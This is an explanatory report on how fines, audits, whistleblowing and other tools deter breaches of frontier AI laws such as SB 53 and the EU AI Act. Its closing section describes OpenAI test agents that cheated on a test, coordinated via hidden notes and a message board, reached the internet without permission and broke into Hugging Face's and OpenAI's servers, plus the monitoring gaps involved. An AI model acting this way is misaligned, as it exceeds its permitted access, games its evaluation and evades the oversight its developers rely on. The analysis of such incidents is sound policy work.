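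The table includes the $60 million row because regulators rarely impose the maximum. SB 53 makes the amount depend on the severity of the violation, and a skipped test may look minor if the model turns out to be harmless. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and to keep the fine proportionate. The gain could also be far larger than $5 million. If launching three weeks early were worth $60 million, even the EU's maximum fine would deter only when the chance of detection exceeded 10 per cent.

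### Counting violations

Penalties "per violation" add up, but none of the three state laws specifies how to count violations. The developer in the example broke its own framework. It may also have published an incomplete transparency report, and its description of the model as "evaluated under our framework" may have been a false statement about compliance. In California, the penalties for those three violations would total at most $3 million, still less than the gain. In New York or Illinois, they could total $7 million if a court treated the second and third as "subsequent" violations even though they arose from the same release. A $7 million penalty would deter the company if the chance of detection were above 71 per cent.

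When detection is less likely, the state has to prove many more violations for the penalties to deter. With a 10 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million per violation, it would need to prove more than 50.

Older laws show how much a penalty can depend on the way violations are counted. Illinois's biometric privacy law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the state's supreme court ruled that a company violates the law every time it scans a person's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle estimated that its damages could exceed $17 billion. The legislature amended the law the next year so that each person could recover only once.

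California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, because it counted more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. A state could also count many violations by a chatbot with millions of users, so a general consumer law may expose an AI company to larger penalties than SB 53, which was written for AI companies.

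### Who can impose the penalties

The table draws on the European Commission's copy of the AI Act and the text of the three state laws: the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's act. The figures for banned practices and high-risk systems come from Agent Liability EU.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it | From |
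|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | A court, if the attorney general sues | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as New York | A court, if the attorney general sues | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
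| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | Mainly national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mainly national authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

New York and Illinois can also charge a large frontier developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, without going to court, if it fails to file its ownership statement. In Illinois, failing to hire an independent auditor carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If a thorough audit costs more than that, a company could save money by not having one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors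 at first, which may raise the price of audits.

The European Commission can fine a developer without suing it. It must first share its preliminary findings, hear the developer's reply and find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. These breaches are much easier to prove than a failure to control a systemic risk, so the first fine under these rules could well be for one of them.

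### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty under SB 53 or under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

The EU has gone furthest towards using its new powers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. They asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) noted that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models on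 the EU market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental.

California has acted under older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Bonta sued in San Francisco on 16 November. The public nuisance claim lets the state ask a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger it allegedly created.

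Nuisance claims can win large sums, but they can take years and can fail on appeal. Californian cities and counties sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in homes and won an order for a clean-up fund, but the companies did not pay until they settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioids and overturned a $465 million award.

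Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states did so in October, alleging that the company presented the chatbot as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young users, Tech Policy Press reported. Merken and Scarcella explain that if an autonomous system committed a crime, the Justice Department could prosecute its developer under existing fraud and computer-crime laws, arguing that the developer had recklessly or knowingly allowed the crime.

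In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the best-known completed fine against an AI developer. Italy's data protection authority had fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

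Becker's formula therefore needs another term, the chance that a detected breach ends in a penalty that survives in court. If that chance is one half, the detection probability needed for a $60 million fine to deter doubles to about 17 per cent. The chance also falls when a regulator has too few staff to build a strong case.

Companies act on their own guesses about these probabilities, and they have little to base them on because there have been no fines yet under the new laws. The first fine could therefore have a large effect. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from US pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, and almost all the improvement came from mills that the regulator had not fined. These fines were generally far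 too small to bankrupt a mill, so the effect probably came from the regulator's new reputation for acting. Enforcement without a fine had no detectable effect.

### Orders, deletion, damages and contracts

An order to withdraw a product can cost a company far more than a fine and takes effect sooner. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The company restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The authority also fined OpenAI, but the fine took 21 months and was then overturned in court.

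In the EU, a developer that ignores an order to change or withdraw its model also risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows officials to start a "structured dialogue" with the developer before they issue an order. In Becker's terms, losing a product that earns $1 billion every three months would deter a $5 million shortcut even if such orders were rare. But withdrawal also hurts the businesses and people who depend on the model, which makes officials reluctant to order it. Officials also can't recall copies of a model whose weights are already public.

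Regulators can also make a company **delete a model** built on unlawful data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission. Deletion takes away what the company gained from the breach, whereas a fine may let it keep the gain. Nobody has yet applied this remedy to a frontier model. A court might find it disproportionate to destroy an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars over a small part of the training data.

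**Damages** go to the people a company has harmed, and can exceed any penalty in the state AI laws. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a claim that its automatic photo tagging had broken Illinois's biometric privacy law. It then shut the feature down in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws don't let individuals sue over violations, but people can still bring ordinary claims such as negligence. Those claims require an injury, so damages do little about a skipped test that hurts nobody.

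**Loss of public contracts** is a sanction for companies that sell to government. US agencies can bar an irresponsible contractor from new federal work, usually for up to three years. They barred BP for about 16 months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The rules allow this only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor, but officials have wide discretion. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Whatever the merits of that dispute, a government that is a major customer can use its contracts to penalise a developer for keeping its safety rules.

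### When a fine becomes a price

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment in which a fine increased the conduct it was supposed to discourage. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After recording late arrivals for four weeks, they introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, at six of the centres for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four centres had no fine.

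Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. When the researchers removed the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed at the higher level. Becker's model predicts that a small fine will have a small effect, but it does not predict an increase in lateness.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, then come to see the extra time as a service they could buy. Or they may have learned from the fine that the worst consequence of being late was $3. Before it, they didn't know how the centre would respond to repeated lateness and might have feared losing their child's place.

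The second explanation fits companies better, since they have lawyers to work out the worst case. A developer that once worried about what would happen if it ignored its own framework can now read in SB 53 that the fine is at most $1 million. The first explanation could apply to the staff who decide whether to run a test, if they start to treat the test as an avoidable expense. Nobody has tested either effect in an AI company. The experiment also involved a trivial fine, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a $600 million one. Its result is a reason to avoid small penalties and to keep other consequences, such as a withdrawal order, available alongside a fine.

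### Distant penalties

The gain from an early release is immediate, but a fine may take years, and Becker's formula doesn't account for that delay. The European Commission opened its case over Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024.

Suppose a company can earn 20 per cent a year on a fast-growing investment, so it divides a future cost by 1.2 for each year of delay. A $600 million fine seven years away is then equivalent to a fine of about $167 million today, and the detection probability needed to deter the $5 million shortcut rises from 0.8 to 3 per cent. That is still low, so delay alone doesn't stop a very large fine from deterring. Delay matters more for penalties that were barely sufficient to begin with.

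Managers may discount the future more heavily than their company does. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch may have left before the company is fined, and shareholders will pay the fine. None of the penalties in the table targets the individual who approved the release. A developer that expects to fail unless it launches first has even less reason to worry about a fine, because it may never pay if it goes bankrupt.

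### Harms too large to pay for

Fines and damages also deter less when the possible harm exceeds everything a company owns, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't lose more than its assets, so it has no financial reason to care about any harm beyond them.

For example, suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $500 million a year, since it can lose only what it is worth. A safeguard that removed the danger for $2 billion a year would save society $8 billion a year on average, yet the company would save at least $1.5 billion a year on average by going without it. Raising the fine above $500 billion wouldn't help, because the company could not pay it.

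When a company cannot afford to pay a settlement, the people who sued it can end up depending on its success for their compensation. This has already happened on a small scale with Clearview AI, which built a face recognition system from billions of online photographs. In 2025 a judge approved a deal to settle US privacy claims by giving the people in its database a 23 per cent stake in the company, which could not afford a conventional settlement.

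Requiring insurance is one response, since an insurer would have its own reasons to demand safeguards. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion either. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it could still afford to. Courts would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been, which experts dispute, and they could act only after a smaller accident. Where a dangerous model might cause a disaster without a smaller accident first, an authority would need the power to stop its release or use before anything went wrong.

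## How do the tools strengthen or weaken one another?

A fine deters only if someone is likely enough to discover the breach, so the value of a sanction depends on audits, whistleblowers and other ways of finding breaches. Two tools are *complements* if each makes the other more useful, and *substitutes* if each makes the other less necessary. The same pair can be either, depending on how people use them.

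### Two chances of catching a breach

Suppose an audit would catch the developer's skipped test with probability *a*, and a whistleblower would reveal it with probability *w*. If the two chances are independent, the breach stays hidden only when both fail. The joint detection probability is then

*1 − (1 − a)(1 − w)*

If audits catch 10 per cent of such breaches and whistleblowers 20 per cent, together they catch 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 per cent. The fine needed to deter a breach is the $5 million gain divided by the probability of detection.

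| Means of detection | Detection probability | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 10% | $50 million |
| Whistleblowing alone | 20% | $25 million |
| Both, independently | 28% | About $18 million |
| Both, but audits catch only what whistleblowers would reveal anyway | 20% | $25 million |

Detection and sanctions strengthen each other because the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Adding whistleblowing to audits raises the chance of detection by 18 percentage points. That adds $108 million to the expected penalty if the fine is $600 million, but only $180,000 under SB 53's cap of $1 million, and the developer still profits from skipping the test. Better detection may have other benefits, such as warning customers and legislators, but it adds little deterrence while fines stay that small.

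Audits and whistleblowing are partly substitutes, because they sometimes reveal the same breaches. Audits that would catch 10 per cent of breaches on their own add eight percentage points to detection if whistleblowers reveal 20 per cent of breaches, and only one point if whistleblowers reveal 90 per cent. When each tool reveals few breaches, there is little overlap, so a government that dropped either one would lose most of the detection it provided.

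Adding a second overseer can reduce the number of breaches caught if the first does less in response. Suppose a regulator's inspections catch 15 per cent of breaches. New mandatory audits catch 10 per cent, and the regulator cuts back its inspections until they catch only 5 per cent. Together, the audits and inspections catch 14.5 per cent, slightly less than the inspections caught before the audits began.

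Regulators do relax in this way. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for companies that police themselves and found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of participating plants, as Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reported. The clear evidence came from plants with clean records. Those plants also had fewer accidental toxic releases after joining, so the regulators probably lost little by scrutinising them less.

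### When both checks miss the same things

Audits and whistleblowing are often not independent. An auditor may learn about a skipped test by interviewing the engineer who could have reported it. If that engineer is afraid to speak, both checks fail. In general, the chance that at least one check catches a breach is *a + w − b*, where *b* is the chance that both would catch it. In the last row of the table, *b* is 10 per cent, and the audits do not increase the chance of catching the breach.

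Average detection rates can also hide a more serious problem, a kind of breach that neither check catches. Suppose half of all possible breaches leave records that many employees see, and audits catch 20 per cent of these and whistleblowers 40 per cent. The other half are known to two executives and recorded nowhere, and neither check catches them. Across all breaches, audits still catch 10 per cent and whistleblowers 20 per cent. Together they catch 26 per cent, only slightly less than the 28 per cent expected if the two checks were independent. But managers who know which breaches stay hidden can choose that kind, and no fine will deter them. A third check would therefore be most useful if it covered breaches the others cannot detect, for example by examining a model's activity on other companies' networks.

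### Tips that tell an auditor where to look

A tip is often too vague to prove a breach on its own. An engineer might know only that something went wrong with the cyber tests in March. Suppose such tips arrive for 20 per cent of breaches, and an auditor finds the breach 80 per cent of the time with a tip and 10 per cent of the time without one. The detection rate is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24 per cent. Audits alone would catch 10 per cent and vague tips alone would catch none, so in this example the two tools are complements: they catch more together than the sum of what each catches alone.

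In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker describe whistleblower programmes as a possible "force multiplier". They think tips could help officials enforce AI chip export controls, which smugglers evade, and international agreements, which countries might secretly break.

An experiment in India suggests that the value of inspections depends heavily on which plants are inspected. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, in the same period as their experiment with auditors, and randomly divided 960 plants into two equal groups. For one group, they roughly doubled the inspection rate and scheduled the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose the plants. Officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant belonged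 to.

The extra inspections achieved little. In plants that neither experiment had changed, about 61 per cent of pollution readings were within the legal limit. The additional visits raised this by 3.7 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant result. Duflo and colleagues attributed the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, and because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for such violators, many of the extra visits produced information that led to no consequence.

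Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would cut emissions further. This supports giving inspectors discretion and better leads.

Because the two Gujarat experiments overlapped, they also offer a rare direct test of whether two oversight tools are complements or substitutes. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, compliance was 3.7 points higher with extra inspections alone, 2.9 points higher with the auditing reform alone, and 2.9 points higher with both than with neither. These estimates suggest that adding the second reform had no further effect, but they are too imprecise to rule out either strong substitution or mild complementarity.

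Random inspections have worked better elsewhere. Preliminary figures in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2017) suggest that randomly assigned US workplace safety inspections reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9 per cent over the next five years. Sending inspectors where they were likely to do the most good could have prevented 66 per cent more injuries at inspected workplaces at no extra cost.

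A tip or an incident report can help an AI regulator decide which of a company's models, teams and millions of records to examine. The regulator needs little help choosing the company, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

### Persuasion with penalties behind it

Regulators have long disagreed about whether to persuade companies or punish them. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), an influential book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, argues that each approach depends on the other. Most businesspeople care about both profit and obeying the law, and which matters more to them may vary from day to day. Companies moved by profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of people who would have complied anyway.

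Ayres and Braithwaite's solution was a pyramid of responses. A regulator starts at the bottom with advice and persuasion, then moves up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking a licence. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, explains that the regulator should stay gentle while a company cooperates and become tougher when it doesn't. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argued that a tax authority with enough legitimacy seldom needs the top of the pyramid. Taxpayers know the coercive powers exist, and persuasion is usually enough.

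The EU AI Act gives officials close to a full range of escalating enforcement steps for general-purpose models, from requests for information and structured dialogue to fines and withdrawal from the market. California's SB 53 provides very few. The state's attorney general can write to a developer and then sue for at most $1 million per violation, so a warning carries little force.

Critics have found several weaknesses in the theory:

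- **It needs repeated contact.** A regulator can respond in kind only if it sees how a company behaves between one visit and the next. Frontier developers release models often enough, but a small office may not be able to examine each one.
- **It can start too gently.** Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that where a risk is potentially catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator can't wait to see how the developer responds to advice.
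- **It relies heavily on the state.** Scott, a scholar of regulation, once made this criticism but later largely revised it, giving more weight to Braithwaite's interest in collaboration between government, business and civil society.
- **It is hard to test.** Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes a description of responsive regulation as an "attitude" that allows many approaches, none of them best everywhere. Almost any success could count in favour of such a theory.

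Braithwaite later modified the theory in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), accepting that severe sanctions at the top of the regulatory pyramid don't always make persuasion work, because violent ones can be counterproductive. His point about violence has little bearing on fines or withdrawal orders.

In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes a pyramid of "networked escalation", a change meant for poorer countries that struggle to get tough with powerful corporations. The regulator gains strength by bringing in other organisations. This approach may be more useful for AI. A small state office facing a large developer could work with other states' attorneys general, insurers, large customers and watchdogs such as the Midas Project.

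### When do companies keep their promises?

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested part of this theory using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Some had committed to self-regulation through the EPA's programme, which offers lower penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The paper examined which of these commitments led to better compliance.

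Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

Surveillance and voluntary commitments therefore seem to work better together, while a direct threat may lead a company to make a promise it doesn't mean to keep. But Short and Toffel didn't assign these conditions at random, so facilities that volunteered without a threat may have been more willing to improve in the first place. Short and Toffel also concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

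On this evidence, government inspections are an important part of what makes a pledge work, and the White House accord provides for none. The results for companies that complied poorly also suggest that a regulator should base its trust in a company on that company's record. The three state AI laws impose the same duties on a large frontier developer whether or not it has kept its past promises, although New York and Illinois set higher penalties for later violations.

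### Choosing a mix

*Smart Regulation* (1998), a study of environmental policy by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, with Darren Sinclair, takes a broader view, in which industry bodies and third parties can apply pressure as well as government. For example, a bank might refuse a loan to a heavy polluter when a regulator has too few staff to inspect the plant. *The politics of regulation* places both this approach and responsive regulation among models that mix incentives. Older models tended to rely mainly on deterrence, people's own motivation or providing information.

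Gunningham and colleagues sorted combinations of tools into four groups.

| Combination | Environmental example | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Usually helps | Public information with almost any other tool | Transparency reports that help auditors, customers and courts |
| Usually gets in the way | A rule requiring particular equipment, with a tax on the same pollution | A law requiring one particular test, with damages for any harm |
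| Helps in the right order | Self-regulation first, then binding rules if it fails | A pledge with a date after which a law takes over |
| Depends on the circumstances | Different kinds of economic incentive used together | Rewards for whistleblowers alongside internal reporting channels |

The combination in the second row is like a pollution tax paired with an equipment rule. The tax lets each plant find its cheapest way to cut emissions, but the rule takes away that choice. A developer that must pay damages has a reason to look for the best safeguard. If the law also prescribes a test, the developer may spend its money on that test and later cite the result in its defence. The combination could still be worthwhile if the developer is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause.

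The main weakness of *Smart Regulation* is that it assumes someone can design the mix of tools. California, New York, Illinois, the EU and the White House have added tools at different times and for different reasons, and none of them can direct the others or tell an insurer when to put pressure on a developer. The theory also gives legislators little help with combinations in the fourth group, because it leaves those to circumstances. Baldwin and Black warned that tools can work on different logics, so a regulator that adds one should consider its effect on those already in use.

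### Where the tools conflict

#### Heavy penalties and candid risk assessments

An honest written account of a model's dangers helps the company's engineers, but it can also help the state prove a breach. Suppose a memo recording a serious doubt raises the chance of a successful case from 10 to 50 per cent. The memo adds $400,000 to the company's expected penalty if the maximum fine is $1 million, and $240 million if it is $600 million. Deterrence requires larger fines, but they also give companies a stronger reason to keep doubts out of their records.

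A regulator can reduce this conflict by imposing smaller fines for problems that a company finds and reports itself, and keeping the full fine for concealment. Under its programme, the EPA can waive the punitive part of a penalty if the company discloses a violation promptly and fixes it. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and it does not extend this relief to repeated violations or those that cause serious harm. Under similar terms, the AI developer would give up its $5 million gain but could avoid the rest of the fine.

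US aviation separates learning from punishment more fully. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to discipline them and removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days.

Both schemes let some rule-breakers receive only light punishment. A company might also wait to confess until it expects to be caught. Short deadlines and a ban on discounts after an investigation has begun would limit this, but officials would have to work out when the company first knew about the violation.

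#### Outside rewards and internal channels

Like outside rewards, stronger legal protection for external reports can lead employees to bypass managers who might have fixed a problem sooner. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers had reported only to senior managers, so he was not covered.

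However, rewards don't seem to have stopped employees from reporting problems internally. In several annual reports, the SEC found that at least three-quarters of the insiders it paid had first raised the matter inside the company or believed that managers already knew. These figures cover only whistleblowers who received awards, so they don't show what others did.

The remedy is to protect internal reports as fully as external ones and let employees keep their claim to a reward while the company responds, as the SEC does for 120 days. The delay gives the company time to correct the fault, but a dishonest company could use it to alter records or identify the employee, and a developer could release another model before the period ended. A limit of 30 days would suit AI better, with no wait when the danger is imminent.

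#### Confidential audits and public scrutiny

Companies show more to auditors who promise to keep secrets, but secrecy also keeps evidence from outsiders who could have checked it. Suppose confidentiality lets auditors catch 30 per cent of breaches instead of 10, but withholds documents from which public watchdogs would have caught 15 per cent. With open documents, auditors and watchdogs together would catch 23.5 per cent, assuming they detect breaches independently, so secrecy would catch more. But if auditors grow lenient because nobody can check their work, and their rate falls to 20 per cent, openness would catch more.

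Governments could get more from both by giving regulators and the public different versions of the report. The regulator would receive the full report, which the Illinois act doesn't guarantee. The public would receive the findings, the reasons for each redaction and a statement of which conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Redactions could expire after a year unless the company justified them again.

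The drawback is that government offices would hold secrets that hostile states and criminals want to steal. They would need secure systems and staff who could understand the material. Companies might also share less with an auditor if they knew that a regulator would receive everything the auditor wrote.

#### Several checks against one weak framework

Adding checks doesn't help if they all use the same poor standard. If a developer's framework promises only "appropriate" cyber testing, an auditor of procedures and an engineer may both have no breach to report. In that case, *a* and *w* are both zero, and so is joint detection.

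Singer and colleagues expect several early decisions, including how detailed these frameworks must be, to shape California's management of AI risk for years. In 1982, Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation" as a solution to the general problem. Each company would write its own rules, but a regulator would have to approve them before they took effect. The company's compliance staff would have to tell the regulator if managers overruled them. SB 53 also has companies write their own rules, but it doesn't require anyone to approve them.

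Approving frameworks would need officials who know enough to reject bad ones, and it could delay good ones. It could also spread mistakes, because if officials required a test that models had learned to recognise, every company would rely on its misleading results.

For that reason, at least one evaluator should be free to choose its own tests and judge whether a model is dangerous, whatever the framework requires. Whistleblower laws that cover dangers as well as breaches, as New York's general law does, also protect people who report dangers that a weak framework misses. Deciding how to respond to such warnings is difficult. A company could fairly object to a fine for failing a standard that nobody had announced. A regulator could instead order more tests or delay a release, but this would sometimes hold back a safe model.

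## What has happened where one tool was missing?

Organisations rarely lack every oversight tool at once. New York City required audits of hiring software but hardly checked whether employers had them done. OpenAI monitored many of its AI agents, but not the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A lawyer at the Dutch tax authority told managers that they had treated parents unlawfully, but the managers did not act on the advice. The tools worked better against Volkswagen's diesel fraud, where outside testers, regulators and an insider each supplied something the others lacked.

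### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer using such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

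On paper, the city had binding rules, independent audits, an oversight body (its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection) and sanctions. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could lead to more than $500,000 in fines.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

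These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only software that plays a dominant part in a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, might not use such software, or might have decided that its software isn't covered. Outsiders can't tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

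Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them, since a rejected applicant could use them in a discrimination claim. The audits may also have varied in quality. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

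In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews of employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one.

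The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in those two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Even if every call had gone through, the helpline would have brought in few complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them.

The missing tool was an overseer that looked for violations. The law's narrow definition could also explain much of the silence, and a stricter department might still have found that many employers were exempt. The Comptroller's comparison is better evidence that enforcement mattered, because the law was the same and only the examiner changed. But the 17 violations were only potential, and 32 companies are too few for a reliable citywide rate.

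The department has since agreed to most of the auditors' 13 recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring algorithms and similar tools affect employees, but it doesn't change who decides whether an employer's software is covered.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran many copies of the models as agents, each with its own task, in closed environments without direct internet access. The account below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

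| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the store and it fails. OpenAI's security team rebuilds it, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and get back onto the internet |
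| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed login details and break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13–19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own research network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the attack and announce its involvement |

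The agents attacked another company while trying to cheat on their test, although nobody had told them to attack it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to California's complaint, however, the company said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If the complaint is right, OpenAI's own monitoring contributed even less than the table suggests.

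#### What each tool could have done

**OpenAI's framework** could have required monitoring of every test involving a highly capable model. The company already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It had also removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour after studying the attack.

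OpenAI now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI put these rules in its published framework, they would be binding under SB 53.

**Incident-reporting law** did not apply. Jonathan Snow, of the state office that receives the reports, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Requiring OpenAI to report the attack would have added little, since the company announced it two days after its first alert. A duty to report the unauthorised internet access in late May might have achieved more, because under California's 15-day deadline the state would have heard about it around 10 June, a month before the attack. But somebody at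 OpenAI would have had to recognise that the access was important, and the state would have needed staff able to respond.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he was running for Congress and had an interest in vindicating the bill. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but the first might not have been finished by July.

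**An auditor** could have asked for a list of tests and checked which ones the company monitored, which would have exposed the gap without anyone having to predict the attack. METR had also documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log all such cases, and it wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the companies' own investigations.

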